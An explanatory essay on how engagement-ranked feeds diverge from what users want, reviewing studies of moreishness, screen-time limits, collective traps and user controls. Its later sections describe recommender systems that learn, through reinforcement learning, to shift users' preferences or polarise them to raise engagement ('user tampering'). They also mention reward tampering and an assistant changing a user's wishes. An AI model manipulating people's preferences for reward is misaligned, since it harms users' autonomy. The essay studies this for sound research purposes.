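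The model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current clip. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value to system 2 of a clip that it still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one clip takes.
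- *q* is the probability, after each clip, that system 2 wants another.
- *p* is the probability that a clip hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

At first, system 2 is still getting something out of the clips. She watches one clip for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The sum 1 + *q* + *q*² + … equals 1/(1 − *q*), and each of these clips brings her *v* and costs her *W*. Eventually system 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when a clip fails to hook system 1. She therefore watches one unwanted clip with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which makes *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted clips on average. These bring her nothing and still cost her *W* each. Adding the two phases gives:

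Expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens as moreishness changes, with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

| *p* | Expected benefit | Expected length in clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 11 |
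| 0.9 | 1 | 19 |
| 10/11 | 0 | 20 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A company that sees sessions grow from 10 clips to 19 might see this as a success, although its user has lost nine-tenths of her benefit. The company can't detect the loss from session length, because better clips could have lengthened sessions just as much. If *p* had stayed at 0 and *q* had risen to 18/19, sessions would also average 19 clips, but her benefit would be 19 instead of 1. On the harmful path, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly goes "cold turkey", which may be the company's first sign of trouble.

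Moreish clips can be good for her, since clips that hook people are sometimes also better. Suppose *v* rises with moreishness, with *v* = 2 + 0.4*p*. Her benefit then climbs from 10 to a peak of 11 at *p* = 0.5 before it falls. A company that maximised session length would go past the peak to about *p* = 0.93, where sessions average nearly 24 clips and she gains nothing.

In the model, system 2 forecasts accurately and decides whether to open the app, so no user keeps returning to a feed that leaves her worse off on average. Experiments on self-control suggest that real people are less consistent than this. Counting only system 2's preferences as the person's own is also a philosophical choice. Frankfurt's willing addict, who endorses his addiction, would object to it, and so might Denise on a Friday night when she has chosen not to make any more decisions.

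### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested for this divergence on Twitter in February 2023. They had 806 users in the United States install a browser extension that collected, and hid from view, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all these tweets in random order and reported what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

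Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of following angry people. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely answers vary; by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more animosity towards a political out-group (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). They also reported more of all four emotions measured: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings for whether users come back.

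Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see ranked political tweets less than the latest political ones (0.18 SD). These findings are milder than the popular belief that feeds give people what they hate. However, Twitter's experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, and the extra time seems to have brought users very little that they said they wanted.

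It also weakens Brown's claim that feeds frustrate second-order desires "by design". Behaviour was a poor guide to what people wanted from political tweets, but overall, ranking by behaviour did no worse than showing the latest posts. And the survey question does not quite measure second-order desires. Someone may want more celebrity gossip, say so when asked, and still wish they didn't want it.

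The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by people's answers about what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty she had judged. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and it was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. People who choose their own feeds may therefore choose tweets that insult their opponents, and a platform that respects their choices will show them those tweets.

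The choice of tweets in the simulation was very limited because Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the twenty, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for participants to say yes to. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced the hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side, so the drawback may be fairly easy to fix.

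### Newer tests

The audit describes a system that X has since replaced, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports a later test on X with 1,120 synthetic accounts during the 2024 US election. The "For You" feed contained 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarising content than the feed of followed accounts. These averages combine very different results for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, and for some kinds of content the effect changed direction. The pattern that Milli's team found therefore seems to have lasted into late 2024, though this test also predates the code that X released in 2026. Because the accounts were synthetic, the test can't show whether anyone wanted the toxic posts.

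*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what people wish for. Young adults arranged their own news feeds, and the researchers measured how much each overlapped with a feed that maximised engagement. The participants' feeds overlapped with it less than randomly ordered feeds did. Yet they contained a similar share of views from across the political divide to the engagement-maximising feed, which conflicts with the worry that feeds based on stated preferences create echo chambers. One reason may be that these participants said they wanted politically diverse news. People may also make more high-minded choices when arranging a feed for a study than when reading news in their free time.

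A platform could instead rank by goals that someone else thinks are good for users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings for six months with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankings promoted posts that might bridge political divides, and one added reliable news. Average use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so a platform can depart from its usual ranking without losing much of its audience. Users reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their wellbeing did not change. None of the five rankings was based on what individual users said they wanted, and a ranking can be good for political life without being closer to a user's own values.

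### What a feed can show people about themselves

Behavioural data may also reveal something that a person has not yet put into words. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix was recommending more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. Brown also imagines Hao, a married man in his forties who rarely thinks about his bisexuality until his feed fills with LGBTQ+ content. He then decides to explore it. A feed can thus help with the self-understanding that Brown counts as part of authenticity, even though it relies on the same crude signals that frustrate second-order desires.

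The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who listen to algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. His example is a wristband that estimates its wearer's mood from her tone of voice. It would be odd for her to rely on its reading to say that she is angry. Brown replies that House and Hao did not defer to anything, since the recommendations only raised a question that they answered themselves. That seems right, but it limits the claim, because a novel or a relative's remark can raise the same question.

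The greater danger is a false clue, like the one Denise might read into her clips about quitting. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a stream of posts for conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her family. She sees the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Ranking models group people by whatever predicts engagement, and the groups need not match any identity a person would recognise. An explanation such as "people like you watched this" would not help Farah, because "like you" could refer to her habits or her postcode. We will probably also hear more from people like House than from people like Farah, who may never discover the mistake.

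Brown therefore wants feeds that users can control and that explain their recommendations, but he notices that these aims can conflict. If House had chosen every playlist topic herself, she would probably never have seen the one that made her wonder. To serve both aims, he proposes that the app tell a user that she often watches videos popular with a certain group and ask whether she wants more of them.

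### Controls and the work of steering

Companies have recently taken some steps in this direction. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the whole app in June, in English. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and can ask for more or less of each, or add new ones. Some recommended posts have a label such as "From Running" that shows which interest produced them. This comes close to what Brown asked for, though a topic explains little. Farah would see that the app had listed conservative Islam as one of her interests, but not why.

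YouTube is testing a custom feed in the United States that viewers create by typing a request, such as guided meditations under ten minutes. Viewers can have only one custom feed at a time, and it expires after 30 days without use. What they watch there may still influence their main recommendations. According to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, they must keep their watch and search history on, so people who turned them off for privacy cannot use the feature.

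Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists many older tools for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including a "not interested" button, a chronological feed, and a reminder after a set time. Denise could use Instagram's new control to ask for fewer clips about quitting. But if she actually wants to stop after twenty minutes, changing the topic won't help, because a feed about gardening may keep her watching just as long. The reminder suits that wish better, but she will see it when she least wants to stop.

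Many people never touch such controls. Social Media Today's *Instagram Rolls Out Algorithm Control Option to All English Speaking Users* predicts, without figures, that most users will ignore Instagram's controls. Brown cites an earlier review that found that many users saw no value in the controls they had, but he notes that those controls were cruder. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with much finer controls. It had sliders for how much the app should rely on signals such as searches or friends' activity, a setting for how far back it should look, and a diary that linked the user's actions to changes in her feed. Participants said these features helped them understand and influence what they saw. Because they only took a guided tour of a mock-up, the study can't show whether people would keep using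 the controls over time.

People who ignore the controls can still steer the feed through what they watch, but Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much patience this takes. Suppose Denise gets 10 units of value from a video about retraining and 8 from a run of clips about quitting, which holds her twice as long. The app offers the clips by default because of other users' habits. If she accepts them, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time and 10 from then on. If γ is the weight she gives to the next offer relative to this one, refusing is worthwhile only if 10γ is greater than 8, so γ must exceed 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which here means that she must look more than five offers ahead. If the clips were worth 9 to her, she would have to look more than ten ahead. A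 user with a shorter horizon takes the clips every time, so the app keeps offering them even though she values the video more.

A button that signals disinterest reduces the burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If that nuisance amounts to 1 unit for Denise, the necessary horizon in this example falls from 5 offers to 3.5, because she can object to the clips without giving all of them up. Both figures are probably too low for a real feed, since Shirali's algorithm starts with information about how each type of user behaves and can identify her type from one refusal. In practice, Denise might skip clips for a week and see little change, and she couldn't tell whether she had been too inconsistent or the app too slow.

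Asking people directly is more promising, but the results depend on how they are asked. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from interviews about what participants wanted with a baseline feed. Participants preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and otherwise had no preference. Another group stated their preferences through a structured manual set-up. They preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most apps offer forms and menus, which may fail partly because people don't have a list of preferences ready to enter. An interview helps them work out what they want, though the interviewer's questions then influence the answer.

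## Why people use feeds longer than they want to

Denise might have watched long past the twenty minutes she intended even if her feed had been full of topics she had chosen. She may lack the self-control to stop, or she may be able to stop but not want to be the only one of her friends who does. A timer might help with weak self-control, but it won't help if she keeps watching because her friends do.

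### Habits and missing stopping points

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. A habit forms when using something today increases a person's demand for it tomorrow. She has a self-control problem if she uses more today than she would have chosen in advance. A habit is not a problem on its own, since someone who practises the piano every day forms one and is usually glad of it.

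Apps can make stopping harder by removing natural stopping points. A newspaper has a last page, but an endless feed loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes. Notifications also bring back people who had already left.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measures the effect of one of these features, autoplay. By default, Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds. Half of the study's 76 participants, all regular users in the United States, turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and the researchers compared both groups' viewing records with those from the previous six months. Without autoplay, people watched 21 minutes less a day and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds.

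Viewers could still press a button to continue when autoplay was off, so autoplay seems to have added viewing that they hardly valued. Some of it may have played after people fell asleep. But participants had generally felt in control of their time on Netflix, and they were split on whether autoplay was worth having. The experiment shows that a default can lengthen viewing, but it doesn't show that anyone had tried to stop and failed.

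There is less evidence on notifications. In interviews for *To Stop or Not to Stop* (Zheng and Choe, 2026), a study of phone use, some people described checking the news or their notifications on waking, getting distracted, and staying on the phone in bed. This is a plausible account of how a notification leads to a session, but the interviews don't show how much time notifications add.

### Paying people to cut down

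In spring 2020, Allcott and his co-authors recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. On average, they spent 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use over three weeks.

People in the bonus group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Their use did not go straight back up, as it would have if the bonus had only restrained them temporarily.

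Participants predicted this persistence quite accurately in surveys, but mostly did not act on what they knew. When they learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, they hardly cut down in advance, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn.

In a separate random draw, the researchers gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people set their limits before they were tempted to exceed them. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% set limits tight enough to restrict them at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

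People's use of the limits is better evidence about self-government than their response to the bonus. Most people will do less of almost anything for money, even if they were doing the right amount before, whereas a time limit is worth having only to someone who expects to want more tomorrow than she now thinks is good for her. However, the surveys walked people through setting limits to match their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues think simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect, and only 5% of their participants had been using any such app beforehand.

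### From 22 minutes to 31%

The paper's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice what the limits removed, because it also includes the use that comes from habits formed by excess use. The calculation starts from the 24.3 minutes a day that the limits cut in their first three weeks, and assumes that the limits eliminated self-control problems. It then uses how quickly the bonus's effect faded to estimate how much use in one three-week period carries over to later ones.

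An extra minute a day in one period directly adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next (roughly 19 divided by 56), 0.10 in the one after, and less and less from then on. If the extra minute continues, these additions come to about 0.49 minutes. But those 0.49 minutes are also use, so they strengthen the habit and add 0.49 × 0.49 more, and so on:

1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96

24.3 × 1.96 ≈ 48 minutes a day

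48/153 ≈ 31%

Only the 24.3 minutes was measured. The rest is a prediction of what would happen if people controlled themselves for long enough to weaken the habit. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that prediction, which implies that the limits should have saved more time as the weeks went by. The saving shrank to 19 minutes by the last week, possibly because people lost motivation. Participants also moved about 12 minutes a day, roughly half of what they saved, to other apps on the same phone.

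Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave figures higher than 31%, so the 31% isn't simply an exaggeration. I would still put more weight on the 16%, because it doesn't depend on a model of habit. People also differ widely from the average. By the paper's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

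The experiment is also getting old. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note in their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) that short videos have spread widely since 2020 and may be among the most engaging parts of social media. Denise's app is therefore closer to what people use now than most of what the experiment measured.

### Limits that people can ignore

Apple's phones include time limits, but a user who reaches one can tap "Ignore Limit" and carry on, as *SwitchTube* (2026) points out. Digital self-control tools generally reduce screen time more when they are harder to override. But a strict limit also locks people out when they have a good reason to continue, and they may then abandon the tool.

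In the 2020 experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, some could not extend it at all, and others, as a compromise, could extend it after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. The reasoning, according to the 2026 brief, is that if temptation passes quickly, people deciding what to do five minutes from now will choose something closer to what they prefer on reflection. Allcott and colleagues still regard the right amount of friction as an open question.

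Even a very short wait can reduce how often people open an app. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a six-week field experiment with 280 users of One Sec, which makes people wait briefly when they open an app and lets them change their minds. They opened the apps 57% less often, though their time on the apps may not have fallen as much, since they may have stayed longer each time. The same paper cites a trial of smartwatch prompts in which screen time fell at first, but the effect faded over two weeks.

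A delay also leaves the decision with the user. If Denise sets a twenty-minute limit, waits five minutes when it runs out, and still wants another half hour, that half hour is more clearly her choice than the time she spent on the night she watched until a quarter past eleven.

### Is it addiction?

The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction. Questionnaires may overstate how common addiction is, because they count habits that many people are happy with as signs of it. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of a more severe kind. The moderate signs included checking the phone on waking and using it to relax before sleep. In the same survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19%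 thought their phones made their lives worse.

Zheng and Choe tried to separate heavy use from failed self-control. For at least two weeks, 37 Android users who wanted to use their phones less received pop-ups asking them to rate, from 1 to 10, whether they should stop using the phone now or continue. Of the 5,772 answers, 28.3% leaned towards stopping. People stayed on the phone for more than five minutes after 51.4% of the answers, but only 14.9% of the answers both leaned towards stopping and were followed by more than five minutes of use. A rule based on time alone would have flagged more than three times as many sessions as one that also considered whether people thought they should stop. The pop-ups tended to catch unusually long sessions, so the share across all phone use is probably lower than 14.9%.

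In their data, when people leaned towards stopping, they were still on the phone five minutes later 53% of the time, compared with 51% when they leaned towards continuing. Part of the reason these figures are so close is that "continue" often meant finishing an email, which might take a minute. Even so, it seems that thinking "I should stop" either had very little effect or was often not much of a decision.

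The interviews suggest that it was sometimes the latter. One man with insomnia knew that using his phone at night was "not ideal", but leaving it on another floor had mostly made him more anxious about sleeping. He had weighed the alternatives and settled for the phone. His "should stop" is closer to a guilty conscience than to the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Regret can also come too late, as it did for a woman who was shocked when the researchers showed her that she had stayed on half an hour longer than she intended.

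The evidence on wellbeing is also inconclusive. The bonus improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better, and the limits improved it by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD. Allcott and colleagues compare these results with an earlier trial in which four weeks without Facebook produced a gain of 0.09 SD, and a 2025 trial in which an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram produced a gain of about 0.05 SD. These effects are small, and feeds can be valuable to people who overuse them. The brief estimates that Americans lose about $20 billion a year through overuse caused by weak self-control, but that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

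To show a failure of self-government, a study has to compare what people did with what they had decided to do. The time limits allow this comparison, and the pop-ups allow it less reliably. Total screen time doesn't, and neither does the 21-minute drop in viewing when Netflix users went without autoplay. The lasting effect of the bonus is evidence of a habit, but not necessarily an unwanted one, since a piano student who took three weeks off might also practise less afterwards. "Addiction" is too strong a word for most people, but it is reasonable for some of the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes a day, if they also want to stop and can't.

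### The price of leaving alone

If Denise's colleagues arranged their evenings out on the app, even perfect self-control would not help her much, because she would miss those evenings if she deleted it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, describe a trap in which people are individually right to use a product even though they would prefer that nobody had it.

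They tested for this in 2023 with American college students. Each student made a series of choices between an account and a sum of money, which revealed the lowest payment she would accept for giving it up for four weeks. If the researchers selected her, a computer drew an offer, and she would quit for that amount only if it was high enough. Since her stated price did not affect the size of the offer, she had no reason to exaggerate. There were three stages:

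1. The student named her price for quitting alone.
2. She named her price again, supposing that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at her university to quit for payment.
3. She chose between all participating students quitting, herself included, and everyone staying. The researchers then added money to the option she had rejected, to see how strongly she felt.

| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
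|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Quitting when the others also had an offer to quit | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user valued being on the platform $55 more than being the only one off it, but $24 less than having nobody on campus use it. Being the only one off TikTok was therefore $79 worse than nobody using it. For Instagram, the difference was $53.

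This is a problem of agency rather than self-control. The student knows what she wants and could stick to a decision, but she can't rid the campus of TikTok by herself. A loose agreement among friends probably wouldn't do it either, because even when the others also had an offer to quit, the average user still wanted $39 to quit too. Some American parents get around a similar problem with the "Wait Until 8th" pledge. They promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, but the promise takes effect only once ten families from the same school and grade have signed.

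The numbers warrant caution. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. The mass deactivation required two-thirds of a university's students, and the researchers never came close to recruiting that many. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance that it would happen at about 45% on average. The researchers also concede that their instructions bordered on deception. But users of map apps who went through the same procedure wanted everyone to keep the apps, so the negative values don't simply reflect a dislike of technology or the wording of the questions.

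Some TikTok users may also have wanted only a temporary break from the platform. Although 60% would have paid for everyone on campus to quit for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Wanting a break doesn't explain the Instagram results, where 57% of users preferred a world without the platform.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they kept using it. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. On TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. A time limit would therefore help TikTok users more than Instagram users, who are more likely to need their friends to leave with them.

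Closing the platform would free these students but make others worse off, since 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users were not willing to pay for everyone to quit. Some people will always have to live with an arrangement that suits the rest, as they do with a bus timetable, and this alone doesn't mean anyone has wronged them. They have a stronger complaint against a company that deliberately makes staying away worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that a company can increase demand this way without improving its product. Instagram's disappearing posts may work like this, because a student who takes the weekend off can't catch up on Monday with what her friends posted on Saturday.

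## How a recommender can gain by changing preferences

A recommender can make people want an app more by changing what they like, which researchers call a preference shift. A recommender that considers only the next clip has to work with the tastes a user already has, but one that plans over many clips can also gain engagement by making those tastes easier to satisfy.

Software can learn to plan this way through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its choices to increase the total reward over many steps. If the reward is engagement, it may learn to show a clip that gets little engagement now but leads to more viewing later. The reason is often harmless, since variety may keep people interested for longer, but the clip may also increase later viewing by changing what the viewer likes.

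### A ten-clip example

Suppose Denise's app can show her calm or partisan clips about the lorry charge. A calm clip always earns 0.6 units of engagement. A partisan clip earns 0.4 at first and 0.1 more after each one she sees, up to 0.9. Over ten clips:

Calm clips: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

Partisan clips: 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.5

Partisan clips, by her original tastes: 10 × 0.4 = 4.0

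A short-sighted system compares 0.6 for a calm clip with 0.4 for a partisan one, shows a calm clip every time, and earns 6.0. A far-sighted system shows partisan clips and earns 7.5, although by Denise's original tastes they are worth a third less to her than the calm ones. The running total for partisan clips is lower at first, equal at the fifth clip, and higher from the sixth, so a system that planned fewer than five clips ahead would never choose them. The app can change Denise's tastes without anyone programming it to, because it only has to detect that engagement rises after a run of partisan clips.

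Short-sighted systems can change people's preferences too. If partisan clips had started at 0.7, the short-sighted system would have shown them every time, and her taste for them would have grown just the same. But it would have chosen them for their immediate reward, and the growth would have been a side effect.

The example also assumes that Denise watches whatever comes up. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to keep their preferences from drifting too far. In the model, recommendations can eventually stop affecting such a person's opinions directly. Denise could protect herself this way only if she noticed the drift.

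### Measuring a shift against a baseline

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict such shifts before a company releases a new ranking. They write a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u*ₜ, a list of numbers, and the item she chooses as a vector *x*ₜ of the same length. They calculate the item's value to her by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the ten-clip example, suppose the first number stands for calm clips and the second for partisan ones. Denise's preferences start at (0.6, 0.4) and end at (0.6, 0.9), so the value to her of a partisan clip, (0, 1), rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

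Nobody can observe *u*ₜ directly, so the researchers train a model on records of what users saw and what they picked. The model estimates each user's next preferences and converts them into a predicted choice, using an assumed rule for how people choose. If it predicts choices well, its estimates of preferences are probably reasonable. To test a new ranking, the researchers use it to select items for a simulated user, have the model predict her pick, add that pick to her history, and repeat.

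Predicting a change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore list some changes that they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag anything that departs far from them. The crudest safe shift is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, meaning how the user's tastes would develop if she saw items picked at random. The distance between the actual shift and the safe one is

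*D* = sum over *t* of (value of *x*ₜ under *u*ₜ − value of *x*ₜ under the safe preferences),

averaged over chance. If Denise's original tastes are the baseline, the partisan strategy has a distance of 7.5 − 4.0 = 3.5, and the calm strategy has a distance of zero.

The distance depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a random feed would have alternated calm and partisan clips, starting with a calm one. Denise's taste for partisan clips would then have grown to 0.8 under that feed, and by those tastes the ten partisan clips are worth 6.0. The distance drops from 3.5 to 1.5. A random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever people upload. If most clips about the charge are partisan, much of Denise's new partisanship will count as natural. Using her original tastes as the baseline avoids this problem, but then every change of mind counts as suspect.

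The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could not know real users' true preferences. The simulated users gradually came to prefer what they expected the feed to offer, like Elster's fox. Users with certain tastes also made more predictable choices, so a ranking could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

| Ranking | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
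|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the short-sighted ranking, but the value of the chosen items, judged by users' initial tastes, fell to about zero. The distance from those tastes was 3.7 for the short-sighted ranking and 7.6 for reinforcement learning. The penalty reversed this pattern but reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few companies would agree.

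A real company would have to rely on estimated preferences. When the researchers did so, the penalised ranking still scored higher, but the unpenalised one looked better than it was. Its combined score on the three measures was 8.91 using estimated preferences and 6.33 using true preferences. A company could therefore use the method to compare two rankings, but would be unwise to treat a good score as proof that a ranking is harmless.

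These figures don't describe real people, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive to change preferences. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful when it announced that the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender influences people's opinions to increase engagement. Their causal diagram shows two paths from a recommendation to the reward. In the path the designers intend, the recommendation affects the user's clicks, which affect the reward. In the other, the recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect her later clicks and therefore the reward.

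The software never observes those opinions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

By their definition, tampering is "learnable" if the software can affect users' opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. The software "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. This distinguishes software that happens to change people from software that has learned to pick items because they change people. The short-sighted system that shows Denise partisan clips because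 they start at 0.7 changes her tastes, but it would have shown the same clips if her tastes had been fixed, so it does not exploit tampering.

AI safety researchers had already studied reward tampering, in which software alters the rule that scores it. In user tampering, the rule stays the same, but the software changes the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering therefore don't apply to user tampering. One that might apply is to score recommendations by a model of the user's earlier tastes. But if Denise later became interested in politics on her own, the app would still score recommendations as if she weren't.

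One study tested whether software would learn to tamper with users' preferences. It simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and had a program make 30 recommendations to each, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source every time. The strongly left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item at first and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Whenever partisan users saw an item from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The program used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much total reward each action leads to.

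With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing items, though these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Nothing could polarise centrist users, who mainly got centrist items.

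The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation can show only that a standard method will find such a strategy where one exists. Field experiments address whether political content has this effect on real people. The strategy also gained very little over a crude program that recommended at random for ten items and then stuck to the source with the most clicks. A company might therefore lose almost nothing by ruling tampering out, but it would have to do so deliberately, because the recommender settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it.

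### Whose preferences should count

Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to raise a problem for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to people's preferences. Most alignment methods assume that preferences stay the same. If they change, someone has to decide whether the assistant should follow Alice's earlier or later preferences, and the assistant may itself have caused the change by soothing her worries about her health.

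The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a single rule for scoring what happens. The 2024 paper replaces it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the person's mind, each written θ. They include her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences.
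- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of her mind, given the current ones and the system's action.
- *R*_θ is the scoring rule she would apply in state of mind θ, so there is one rule for every θ.

In the ten-clip example, θ is Denise's taste for partisan clips. She prefers calm clips when θ is 0.4 and partisan ones when it is 0.9. No strategy is best by both standards, which makes the problem "normatively ambiguous". Nobody can calculate what the app should do without first choosing which scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice and find a flaw in each.

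| Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each moment's self, for that moment | The system gains by making later selves easier to please |
| The final self, for everything | The system gains by winning over the final self, by any means |
| The initial self, for everything | The system holds people to views they might outgrow |
| The self she would have become without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that self, and may still push her away from it |
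| Each moment's self, but the system must leave her development unchanged | The system can do little or nothing |
| The present self, for the next step only | The system ignores later harm and plans badly |
| One self that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the system may still push her away from it |
| Every self she could become, each with a veto | Often only inaction survives the vetoes |

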